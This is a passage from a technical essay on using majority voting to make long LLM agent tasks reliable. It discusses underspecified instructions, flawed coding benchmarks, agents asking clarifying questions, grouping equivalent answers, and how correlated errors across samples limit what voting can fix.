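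Many of these failures are ordinary faults, because the agent could see the standard it violated. In 21 of 100 failed runs that Liu and colleagues audited, the agent ran a check that printed the violation but never changed the code in response.

There is also evidence that models often meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products), wrote prompts that stated some of them, and measured how often the outputs met the rest. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the model met an unstated requirement more than 98 per cent of the time. That share was 70.7 per cent for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9 per cent for conditional requirements, such as a warning about the weather where it matters. Where the model reliably meets an unstated requirement,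 its defaults define the correct output as a truth table would, and voting can work as the theorems describe. On average, leaving a requirement out cut the rate at which models met it by 22.6 per cent. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest of the three, o3-mini, was best at meeting unstated requirements.

These defaults can also change without notice. After one OpenAI update, GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt did not request it. Across updates of two model families, compliance dropped sharply almost twice as often for unstated requirements as for stated ones. An error rate measured against an unstated standard may therefore not hold for the next version of the model.

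### The share of failures that MAST assigns to specification

A widely cited figure suggests that specification issues are the largest source of failure in multi-agent systems. The figure comes from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) based on a study of seven such systems on more than 200 tasks. Six expert annotators helped sort the failures into 14 modes in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares as 41.77 per cent for specification issues, 36.94 per cent for misalignment between agents and 21.30 per cent for verification.

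The first category is less about ambiguity than its name suggests. In the current version of the taxonomy, based on 1,642 traces, it accounts for 44.2 per cent of failures, but it includes agents that repeat finished steps or fail to notice that they should stop, which can happen even when the instructions are clear. The two failure modes closest to the subject of this section are disobeying the task specification (11.8 per cent) and failing to ask for clarification (6.8 per cent), which belong to different categories. Disobeying a clear specification is also an ordinary fault. The percentages also depend on the unit. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* counts traces instead of failures, and finds at least one failure from the specification category in 58.1 per cent of them.

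Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, found contrary evidence in a finer count. They classified local errors in 1,828 traces, more than half of them from the MAST data, and attributed only 2.8 per cent to misunderstanding of the task, role or setting. Failed tool calls and unsuitable actions made up nearly half. Their count excludes the errors that decided a trace's outcome, where a wrong reading would do the most damage. It also relies on a model to judge each step from the trace, and that model would see little sign of a wrong reading that the agent carried out competently. Most of the traces come from benchmark questions in mathematics, general knowledge and web search, which are better specified than a customer's request. Together, the two studies don't establish how many failures in ordinary use come from ambiguity.

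### Benchmarks with hidden standards

SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 problems from public software projects. An agent receives the code and a description of a bug, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4 per cent of the 138.

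In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected working repairs. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for functionality that the description had not mentioned. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical routine, but the tests covered three.

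These percentages apply to problems chosen because a strong model struggled with them. The flawed problems make up at least about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, since the auditors did not review the other problems. A voting experiment on such a benchmark would show errors that no amount of sampling removes, and the experimenter could easily mistake them for the model's errors.

Models sometimes passed these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the model's reasoning shows it recalled from the software's release notes. OpenAI found signs that every frontier model it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. Training had exposed the models to the hidden standard for those problems, so success on them is little evidence of how an agent will do when its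 user's standard has never been published.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4 per cent of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and human engineers put the share at 34.1 per cent. The agents could inspect the whole project, so they could distinguish ambiguity that nearby code resolves from requirements that nobody could have inferred. The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, so if about 30 per cent are broken, at least a tenth of all tasks are both broken and passed. Some tests were lenient enough to accept incomplete work, and models may have passed other broken tasks from memory.

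### Whether the instruction is to blame

One can reply that an agent has made no error if it follows a reasonable reading of its instruction, and that the fault lies with the ambiguous instruction or the bad tests. This is a fair way to assign blame. It also fits the theorems, since von Neumann did not claim that a machine would compute a function its designer had failed to specify.

The reply keeps the theorem true but changes what it guarantees. With enough votes, every step follows the most common answer to its prompt. On the Towers of Hanoi, that answer is also what the user wants. But the shop owner who requested a retry module may get one that charges customers twice, even though no fault occurred in execution.

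The agent, rather than the user, is sometimes to blame. Liu and colleagues found evidence in project files for about half of the missing requirements, so a careful agent would not have needed a better instruction for those. In a long trajectory, the agent also writes many of the instructions itself. It splits the task, leaves notes for later steps and may write briefs that other agents misread. If step 4,999 produces an ambiguous plan and step 5,000 follows the wrong reading of it, the ambiguity is a fault of step 4,999, and taking more samples at step 5,000 will not correct it.

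### Asking the user

An agent can ask what an instruction means, which gives it an advantage over the noisy gates in the threshold theorems, because one answer can resolve an ambiguity that no number of votes could. The evidence on how well agents use this ability is mixed.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a model to cut most of the detail from the 500 problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified. A second model played the user and used the full description to answer the agents' questions. When the prompt required agents to ask questions, they solved up to 74 per cent more problems than without questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the score it got with the full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent.

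When asking was optional, the agents often did not ask. Claude Sonnet 4, told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, failed to ask in 44 per cent of the cases where it should have, and asked in 8 per cent of those where it had no need to. A prompt that called questions critical to success reduced these figures to 18 and 3 per cent. Qwen 3 Coder, which solved the full problems about as well, asked no questions under any of the three prompts. The shortened descriptions were vaguer than most real ones, which should have made the gaps easier to notice.

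Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested models from early 2026 on 300 programming and database tasks. Each task had three to five gaps (missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictions). Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 per cent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when all the gaps were filled, but 39 per cent when it had to decide for itself what to ask. Its questions covered 61 per cent of the gaps, and a little over half of the questions were relevant. On the programming tasks, no model's questions covered more than 37 per cent of the gaps. The fall in success is probably larger than in ordinary work, because the designers kept only tasks that agents could almost never pass by guessing.

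Trinh and colleagues also found that many gaps become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61 per cent of the gaps when it had access to the database, but only 11 per cent when it did not. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss most of the gaps that appear later, while one that asks as it works needs the user to remain available. If one step in a thousand needed an answer, a million-step task would require the user to answer a thousand questions.

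Newer models do much better when told to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent can question a simulated client without limit, then writes the software with no further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 per cent of the tasks without questions, 49 per cent with them and 75 per cent when it received the complete requirements at the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash the figures were 5, 39 and 71 per cent. GPT-6 Astra had the best score with questions, at 67 per cent. For the two smaller models, asking questions closed somewhat more than half of the gap between their scores with incomplete and complete requirements.

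Part of the remaining loss comes from requirements that the agent never asked about, and part from answers that it misunderstood. When Li and colleagues tested the agents on requirements that the client had fully explained, 3 to 6 per cent of the replies were wrong. These are ordinary faults again, because the prompt contains the standard for a correct reply, and voting can help. Asking questions cannot help with requirements that the user does not know, like the shop owner's.

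Voting can also reveal disagreement, and the program could then stop and ask instead of drawing more votes. If samples split 60 to 40, five of them will disagree 91 per cent of the time. If only one sample in a hundred takes the intended reading, five samples will reveal the split about 5 per cent of the time. Disagreement also has many harmless causes. According to *CONTRA* (2026), an earlier method that derived questions from differences between sampled programs asked many unnecessary ones, whereas models that decided for themselves when to ask often missed necessary ones. *CONTRA* therefore writes programs for the different possible answers to a question and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. On a benchmark of ambiguous programming problems, it balanced unnecessary and missed questions better than the methods it was compared with.

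### Tests and written conventions

Tests give a step a defined standard, since an output counts as correct if it passes. But someone has to write the tests, and the audits show that even experienced programmers' tests often fail to match the task. An agent can therefore reduce its error rate on a test to zero and still deliver the wrong program. Mismatched tests can accept wrong programs or reject correct ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that tests often barely checked the required function. In one case, the "is not one of" operator in the original software wrongly did the same as "is one of", and the tests had been copied from before the correction, so only a wrong program could pass.

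Written conventions are the easiest way to make many steps share a choice, as the last row of the 60/40 table shows. A project file that prescribes UTC settles the time zone for every later call. But a model has to follow everything in the file at once. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on stated requirements fell by up to 19 per cent as they added more requirements to a single prompt, up to a maximum of 19 requirements. Stating only the requirements that a model did not already meet by default improved accuracy by 4.8 per cent on average, but someone then has to measure those defaults, and measure them again when the model changes. A convention also cannot cover a case that its author did not foresee, and in such a case the samples revert to the common reading.

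## Voting when the possible outputs are unlimited

Voting can fail even on a step with a perfectly clear specification if the correct output can take many forms. Von Neumann's lines carry either a pulse or nothing, and votes between two values have two convenient properties. If many independent votes are each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is almost certainly right, as Condorcet showed for juries in the eighteenth century. If each vote is more likely to be wrong, inverting the result almost certainly gives the right answer. The political philosopher Goodin points out that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40 between two propositions, the average voter must be right either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. Anyone who learns which percentage is correct also knows which proposition is correct.

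When the output is text, code or a plan, learning that one output is wrong excludes only that output. With a small set of possible outputs, the right one can sometimes be found even if most votes are wrong. For example, if a part outputs the right digit 5 per cent of the time and each of the nine wrong digits about 10.6 per cent of the time, the right digit is the one it outputs least often. Rarity can't identify the right text, because nearly all possible texts never appear in a sample. Right answers may also differ from one another, so they can split the vote and lose even when most votes are right.

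### When the most common answer is right

With more than two possible answers, the usual method is plurality voting, in which the answer with the most votes wins even if it has less than half of them. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends Condorcet's theorem to this case. If voters are independent and each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the correct option is the most likely winner, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. The second condition is the positive margin that Zhao and colleagues require at every state.

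A large output space can therefore help, because wrong answers can spread over more options. In List and Goodin's calculations, if 51 voters each have a 51 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority is right with a probability of 56 per cent. With five options, if each voter has a 35 per cent chance of choosing the right one and a 20 per cent chance of choosing its strongest rival, the probability that the right option wins is 88 per cent. Voting needs far more voters when the lead is narrow. If those chances are 21 and 20 per cent, the right option is the sole winner only 31 per cent of the time, even with 301 voters.

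*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if some wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the probability that voting returns the right answer falls to zero as the number of samples grows. Voting can fail this way even when a model is often right, if its right answers differ in wording.

For example, suppose an agent has to explain why a program crashed. Thirty per cent of its samples give the right explanation, spread evenly over 50 wordings. Another 5 per cent give the same short wrong answer, "The file is missing", and the rest are wrong answers that hardly ever repeat. In 100 samples, about 30 will be right, but a program that counts identical texts will split them among more than twenty candidates with one or two votes each. "The file is missing" will get about five votes.

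When the right answer is split among many wordings, each less probable than a single wrong answer, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) shows that if two answers have probabilities p and q, with q the larger, the chance that the less probable one gets at least as many votes in N samples is below e to the power −N(√q − √p)². Suppose the right answer has a probability of 30 per cent, split evenly among 50 wordings, and one wrong answer has a probability of 5 per cent. With 500 samples, the chance that any of the 50 wordings gets as many votes as the wrong answer is at most about 0.1 per cent. If the program could recognise the 50 wordings as one answer, the same bound implies that 50 samples would put the right answer ahead with a probability above 99 per cent.

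Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, study tasks in which each input has up to ℓ correct answers, just as a theorem may have several valid proofs. If the votes for correct answers divide evenly among ℓ answers, a single wrong answer wins if it gets more than 1/(ℓ + 1) of all votes. This threshold falls from half the votes when there is one correct answer to less than 2 per cent when there are 50.

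### Noise over a large alphabet

The limit of (q − 1)/q that Tan and colleagues found for gates with q symbols assumes votes with very many inputs and symmetric noise, in which a faulty gate gives each wrong symbol equally often. With only three inputs, more symbols help much less, because two of the three usually have to match. The limit for restoring a signal is then 1/6 with two symbols and stays below 1/5 with any number of symbols.

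Tan and colleagues also consider uneven errors. If a share c of all errors falls on the most likely wrong symbol, a vote with very many inputs works up to a fault rate of 1/(1 + c), where the right symbol and that wrong one become equally common:

| Share of errors that fall on the likeliest wrong answer | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 11% (ten symbols with symmetric noise) | 90% |
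| 50% | 67% |
| 87% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% |

A language model's wrong answers come from the same learned probabilities as its right ones, so common misconceptions, near misses and solutions to similar, more familiar problems are much more likely than other wrong answers. If errors were instead spread evenly over all possible texts, the share that fell on the most common wrong answer would be practically zero, and two matching answers would settle almost any question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. If one model's samples were as concentrated as that, the tolerable error rate would be 53 per cent, hardly higher than with two options.

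*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) makes the milder assumption that each wrong answer, ranked from most to least likely, is less likely than the one before it by a constant factor. If that factor is one half, the most likely wrong answer accounts for half of all errors, so the right answer needs more than a third of the samples to win the vote.

Raising the temperature is one way to try to scatter the errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, raised it from 0.2 to 1.0 for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. At least one of 30 samples was then more likely to be right, but the accuracy of the plurality vote did not change. The added variety went into wrong answers, and the most common answer to each question mostly stayed the same.

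A large output space also helps by making some errors visible. Tan and colleagues added a third symbol to a two-symbol alphabet and used it only to signal an error. This raised the tolerable fault rate for two-input gates from 8.86 to 16.7 per cent. MAKER benefits similarly when it discards replies in the wrong format, since most strings of characters are not legal positions of twenty disks.

### Recognising equivalent answers

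If correct answers differ only in form, a program can try to group them before it counts the votes.

**Converting answers to a fixed format.** The program extracts the answer from each reply, rewrites it in a standard form and counts exact matches. "3 March 2026" and "March 3rd, 2026" both become 2026-03-03. This works well for numbers, names and moves in a puzzle. It fails when an answer is ambiguous (03/04/2026 is 3 April in London and 4 March in New York) or when a reply contains no short answer to extract. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) gives HotpotQA, a set of questions with free-form answers, as a case where even fairly short replies are hard to categorize.

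Plans can have a fixed format too. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models plan disaster responses with 26 tools, each with defined inputs and outputs. A program standardised the plans and grouped identical ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote 32 plans for each of 183 tasks. At least one plan was correct for 154 tasks, but the vote returned a correct plan for only 129.

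The format rarely caused these losses. Chen and colleagues audited 60 cases from across their experiments in which a wrong plan had beaten a correct one, and found real errors in 57 of the winning plans, such as a wrong tool or the wrong data passed between tools. So even when a fixed format solves the problem of wording, a popular wrong answer can still win the vote.

**Clustering by meaning.** An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) grouped samples with similar lists and returned the sample nearest the centre of the largest group. Compared with picking a sample at random, this gained up to 17 percentage points on mathematics problems and up to 4 on short programs. On news summaries, it gained about one point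 on a score that counts the words shared with a reference summary. That score gives little credit for a good paraphrase, which may partly explain the small gain.

Similar texts can differ in the one detail that matters, as with the invoice totals in the Six Sigma Agent. "Delete files older than 30 days" and "delete files newer than 30 days" differ by only one word. Similarity also doesn't divide texts into clear groups, since text A may be close to B, and B to C, when A and C are far apart. The clustering rule then determines the groups, and sometimes which answer wins the vote.

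Code allows a better comparison because programs can be run. The system samples many programs, runs them all on the same inputs and groups those that give the same outputs. This doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) describes a version that returns a program only if the largest group contains at least a set share of the samples, and otherwise gives no answer. This cut the error rate among returned programs from about 65 per cent to about 2 per cent. Most of the remaining errors came from misread instructions.

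This method assumes, as *UCoder* (2025) states, that correct programs behave alike while incorrect ones fail in diverse ways. Both parts of this assumption can be false. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) uses a contest problem in which a program must fill the gaps in one string so that the letters of another appear in it in order. For the strings "a??" and "ab" there are 51 correct results. Two correct programs that fill the spare gap with different letters count as different answers, the same problem as with the 50 wordings. The same paper describes models that repeat the same error from sample to sample, so the largest group of matching programs can be wrong.

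The published gains from grouping programs by behaviour depend heavily on the comparison. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) tested three Gemini models on two sets of short Python problems, with 50 samples per problem. Grouping by behaviour beat a stricter vote by 19 to 52 points. But the stricter vote did worse than taking the first program without a syntax error, and it discarded every program that crashed on any test input, including inputs that the task did not allow. The paper's own grouping method scored between 1.9 points lower and 1.8 points higher than that first program. There was little left to gain, because on most problems the largest group already contained 38 to 48 of the 50 programs.

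The gains are larger on harder problems. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) tested voting on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, with 64 samples per problem. A single sample from the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct was right 30.8 per cent of the time, and voting by behaviour raised this to 41.2 per cent. At least one of the 64 samples was right on 48.9 per cent of the problems, so voting achieved more than half of the improvement possible from choosing among the samples. They gave a program partial credit for each input on which it agreed with another, because correct programs may differ on a single edge case. They used the benchmark's own test inputs, which an agent at work would not have.

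An agent has to find its own inputs, and their quality matters more than the rule for counting votes. Using the same programs, Jiang and colleagues raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash from 86.6 to 97.2 per cent by replacing the few examples in the problem descriptions with inputs that a model had written to cover different kinds of cases. With the same inputs, three counting rules gave results within 1.4 points of one another.

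Model-written inputs can be invalid, so *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) also had a model write programs to check them, and kept an input only if at least 75 per cent of those programs accepted it. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) instead uses fuzzing, which automatically generates large numbers of inputs, and groups programs by how similarly they behave.

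The simplest way to vote on free-form text is to put all the samples into one prompt and ask a model which is the most consistent with the others. This works for any kind of text, but the model has to read every sample. Ontalvilla and colleagues found that accuracy often fell as the number of samples grew, by about two points on short programs with a Llama model, for example, and that long samples could exceed the context window. More votes can therefore make this method less accurate, whereas the threshold argument depends on redundancy making errors rarer. *SLM-MUX* (2025) found that a measure of agreement based on embeddings predicted whether programs were correct better than a small model's judgement did.

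### Errors in the grouping

MAKER leaves the comparison of answers to an ordinary program. If a model has to decide whether two answers are equivalent, the voting organ becomes fallible again, as it was in von Neumann's machines. The example of the crashed program shows how different grouping errors affect the result:

| What the grouping does | Largest right group | Largest wrong group | Result |
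|---|---|---|---|
| Separates every wording | 0.6% | 5% | Wrong |
| Groups all equivalent answers correctly | 30% | 5% | Right |
| Divides the right answers into seven equal groups | 4.3% | 5% | Wrong |
| Merges half of the scattered wrong answers | 30% | 32.5% | Wrong |
| Adds "The file is missing" to the right group | 35%, partly wrong | below 1% | Wrong one time in seven |

In the last case, the right group wins easily, but the voting procedure still has to return one of its members, and a random pick will be wrong 5 times in 35. This cannot happen with exact matching, where all members of a group are identical. Ontalvilla and colleagues reduce the risk by choosing a central member, while Jiang and colleagues choose the shortest program. *CoSPlay* (2026) adds a program to a group only if it is compatible with every program already there, which makes mistaken merging less likely but may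 leave correct programs in separate groups.

Drawing more samples does not necessarily correct these errors. If the grouping changes a right result into a wrong one at one step in a thousand, regardless of the number of samples, a run of a million steps will contain about a thousand such errors.

Language models can help here by judging whether two answers are equivalent, which is a yes-or-no question even when the answers are long and free-form. Voting works best when there are only two possible outputs, so a system can ask a model this question several times and take the majority. This requires a model that is right more than half the time on each pair it compares, and it requires many more calls. Comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 comparisons before any repetition, though comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group of equivalent answers takes far fewer.

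### Why long outputs favour tiny steps

Long outputs rarely match even when they are all correct. If a function involves ten free choices between two equally good alternatives, such as the name of a variable or the order of two statements, it has 1,024 correct versions, each with less than 0.1 per cent of the samples. Wrong versions also differ from one another, so first-to-ahead-by-k voting may go on for a very long time without a winner. The answers most likely to repeat are short ones, such as a refusal or "no solution exists", and these may well be wrong.

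Free choices make matching replies rarer even if the model never errs. This is a reason for tiny steps separate from the one Meyerson and colleagues calculated, which is that cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call. Their formula accounts for errors but assumes that all correct replies match.

If each call makes only one choice, such as a variable's name, the vote settles that choice, and every later prompt can include it. But when two equally good alternatives are equally likely, reaching a lead of four takes 16 votes on average, compared with about four when nearly all samples agree. A designer can avoid these votes by fixing the choice in advance, as the strategy in MAKER's prompt fixes every move.

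Some tasks are hard to treat this way because their parts cannot be judged separately. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a plan feeds a map of segmented objects into a landslide-detection tool that should receive the generated image. Every connection in the plan is formally valid, and the mistake is visible only when one considers what the later step is for. Similarly, whether a sentence belongs in a summary depends on what the other sentences cover, and whether the first step in a proof is good may depend on an idea that comes much later.

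Meyerson and colleagues expect this difficulty when they extend their method from execution to insight. They write that a more general system would have to handle, among other problems, inexact matches between insight steps and failures of the matching process. Their multiplication experiment avoided matching because the calls that voted on how to split a problem chose from a short list of proposals.

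Voting on a short list can still fail, because two good proposals can split the votes and let a bad one win, or the list may contain no good proposal. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) took 16 responses to each of 150 questions from three models. When the majority was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the responses only 43 per cent of the time. In the other 57 per cent of cases, no method of grouping or choosing among those responses could have found it.

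Code can often stay in larger pieces, because a program can run two 50-line functions and compare their behaviour even if they share no line of text. The size of a step therefore depends partly on what a program can compare. A summary or a strategy can't be run, so the system must either divide it into parts that may not make sense separately or rely on a model to judge which versions are equivalent.

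## Repeated samples of one model that share a mistake

Voting can fail even when a step has one short correct output and a program compares the answers without error. A common explanation, that samples from one model are correlated because they share weights and training, is true on average over many prompts but false for any single prompt.

### Independent samples with correlated errors

When a program sends the same prompt twice, the model draws both replies independently from the same probabilities, so a mistake that is likely in one reply is equally likely in the other.

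Suppose an agent has to round invoice amounts down to whole pounds, but in 80 per cent of samples the model misreads the instruction and rounds to the nearest pound. For an invoice of £12.30, both rules give 12, so every sample is right. For an invoice of £12.70, 80 per cent of samples give 13, which is wrong. If half of the invoices are of each kind, a sample is wrong 40 per cent of the time on average. If one sample is wrong, the pence must be 50 or more, so a second sample for the same invoice will be wrong 80 per cent of the time. Across all the invoices, two samples for the same invoice are therefore both wrong twice as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

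Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, express this as a formula. Let θ be the probability that a sample is right for a particular prompt, and μ the average of θ over all prompts. The correlation between two samples of the same prompt is then

ρ = Var(θ) / (μ(1 − μ))

In the invoice example, θ is either 1 or 0.2, so ρ = 0.16/0.24, or about 0.67. The correlation ρ would be 0 if all prompts were equally hard, and 1 if the model always succeeded on some prompts and always failed on the rest. It therefore measures how much prompts differ in difficulty, and it can be high even when no sample influences another.

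Measurements support this account. Bay and Yearick found almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that on any single problem the chance of failing every time falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as it would if the attempts were independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič predicted the accuracy of votes among up to 30 samples by assuming that the samples for each question were independent. Their predictions for 13 models on five benchmarks were off by half a percentage point on average.

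Samples from one prompt can be dependent if they share random draws. If a program generates one chain of reasoning and branches only near the end, any mistake in the shared part appears in every branch. MAKER avoids this by generating every reply from the prompt alone.

### What unlimited votes converge to

The error on the £12.70 invoice is systematic, because the model's most common answer is wrong. The margin is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. First-to-ahead-by-3 voting returns the right amount 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a single sample. If the model always rounded to the nearest pound, every sample would repeat the mistake and the votes would be unanimous, as they are for the £12.30 invoice.

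*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that the bound Zhao and colleagues use for correct modal answers also holds for wrong ones. Voting therefore settles on a wrong modal answer as quickly as on a right one with the same lead.

Repeated samples from one prompt meet the threshold theorems' condition that copies must not fail together. But at some prompts a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, which violates the condition that the fault rate must be bounded in every state.

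Now let f be the share of steps with a wrong modal answer. As the required lead k grows, the error rate on the other steps falls to zero, while the chance of getting one of these steps right also falls to zero. A run of s steps can therefore succeed only if it contains none of them. If they occur at random, the probability of success tends to

(1 − f)ˢ

however large k is. For a 95 per cent chance of completing a million steps, f must be below about 5 × 10⁻⁸, or one step in 20 million. If f is one in a million, the chance of success is at most 37 per cent, and if f is one in 100,000, it is about 1 in 22,000. These figures change if wrong modal answers cluster. A misread instruction that appears in every prompt of one task may ruin that task and leave the others untouched.

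Voting can still succeed on steps where the right answer is only slightly ahead, but these steps determine how many votes the program needs. For an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per step, the program needs a lead of 4 votes if samples are right 99 per cent of the time. If they are right 55 per cent of the time and all the wrong ones agree, it needs a lead of 89, which takes about 890 votes. The program usually cannot tell in advance which steps are close, so it has to use the larger lead on every step.

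The following table compares three tasks of a million steps, with a target of 95 per cent success and wrong samples that all agree:

| Steps in the task | Average error rate | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples are right 99% of the time on every step | 1.00% | 4 | 4.1 |
| The same, except that one step in 1,000 has samples right only 55% of the time | 1.04% | 50 | 51 |
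| The same, except that one step in 1,000 has samples right only 45% of the time | 1.05% | No lead is enough | – |

The second task needs a lead of 50 rather than 89 because only about a thousand of its steps are close. The average error rates are almost identical, yet the first task needs few samples, the second needs twelve times as many, and the third is impossible. A test on 100 random steps would have a 10 per cent chance of including one of the unusual steps. After finding one, the tester would still need about 270 samples to distinguish a success rate of 55 per cent from one of 45 per cent with 95 per cent reliability.

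A log that records only whether each answer was right also leaves out whether the wrong answers agreed. In an example from *Which Answers Agree?* (2026), eight of 20 answers are right. A vote among nine of the 20 picks the right answer 20.5 per cent of the time if the wrong answers all match and 97.8 per cent of the time if they all differ.

### The effective number of votes

Many papers summarise the effect of correlation in one number. If N samples have a correlation of ρ, their effective number is

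N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey research, where ten people from one household provide less information about a country than ten people from different households. With ρ = 0.3, eight samples count as 2.6 independent ones, and adding more samples can never raise the count above 1/ρ, or 3.3.

Bay and Yearick show that this number describes how precisely repeated samples measure a model's average success rate, not whether a vote picks the right answer. It therefore can't stand in for the number of independent voters in Condorcet's theorem. Two examples show how large the difference can be.

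Suppose samples are always right on half of the prompts and right 60 per cent of the time on the other half. The correlation between samples is 0.25, so the effective number of independent samples never exceeds 4. The right answer is still the most common one on every prompt, so a vote over enough samples will get every prompt right. Suppose instead that samples always fail on one prompt in a million and are right 99 per cent of the time on the rest. The correlation is only about 0.0001 and the effective number can reach 10,000, but a task of a million steps succeeds at most 37 per cent of the time, however many samples are used in the vote.

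The correlation limits how much voting can improve average accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that when answers are simply right or wrong, unlimited voting changes average accuracy by at most 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ), where μ is the average accuracy of a single answer and ρ is the correlation. In their tests, ρ ranged from 0.53 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.78. With ρ at 0.78 and μ at 80 per cent, voting could add at most 7 percentage points. The gains they observed were about a tenth to a fifth of the bound.

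Varying the prompts might reduce the correlation between a model's errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested this in AIMO 3, a competition in which AI systems solve 50 mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem eight times, and the system chose an answer by weighted vote. With the same prompt each time, the system averaged 39.3 over 21 runs. Nitarach then replaced some of the prompts with ones that told the model to try small cases first, to work backwards or to classify the problem before solving it. Three such mixtures scored 40, 40 and 38. A prompt that told the model to write code first scored 41, but then 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated the test.

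Varying the prompts did not help here, though the test could have missed a small benefit because the score with unchanged prompts ranged from 34 to 42. One of Nitarach's two explanations is that the alternative prompts were worse. This fits the scores of the three strategies, which ranged from 36 to 39 when all eight attempts used the same one.

The other explanation, that the errors were already uncorrelated, rests on a calculation that does not work. Nitarach estimated ρ separately for each problem, using the fraction of correct attempts on that problem as the average success rate. With N attempts, the formula then simplifies to −1/(N − 1), or −0.14 for eight attempts, regardless of how many were correct. The calculation also leaves out the problems on which all attempts succeeded or all failed, and these contribute most to the correlation across problems.

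The competition's organisers found that gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 of the problems at least once in 20 attempts, six more than the average score with voting. For some of those six, the right answer may have appeared among the eight attempts and lost the vote, while for others it may not have appeared at all.

### Near-identical votes in approve-or-reject tasks

The highest correlations come from tasks where a model gives only a verdict. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models had to approve or reject four kinds of item:

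- factual claims, which they compared with a piece of evidence
- worked solutions to mathematics problems, half of which contained a planted arithmetic error
- short programs, some with a planted bug
- answers to questions that invite common misconceptions

Each model judged every item once at a temperature of 0 and three times at 0.7. Samples from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three samples reduced the average loss, a weighted measure of wrong approvals and wrong rejections, by only 0.001.

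These correlations refer to hidden scores that Li and Hai assume behind the votes. In their model, the score for each vote is

√ρ W + √(1 − ρ) ε

where W is common to all votes on an item and ε differs from vote to vote. Both follow the standard bell curve. A vote is right if its score is below a cutoff, which the model sets so that a single vote is right with probability p. In a very large committee the individual parts balance out, so the majority is wrong exactly when the common part alone exceeds the cutoff. The error that an infinite majority leaves is therefore

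Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. When all votes come from one model, W represents how hard the item is for that model. The formula then gives the share of items on which the modal verdict is wrong, which is f.

| Correlation of the hidden scores | Error left if one vote is right 80% of the time | Error left if one vote is right 99% of the time |
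|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | about 10⁻¹³ |
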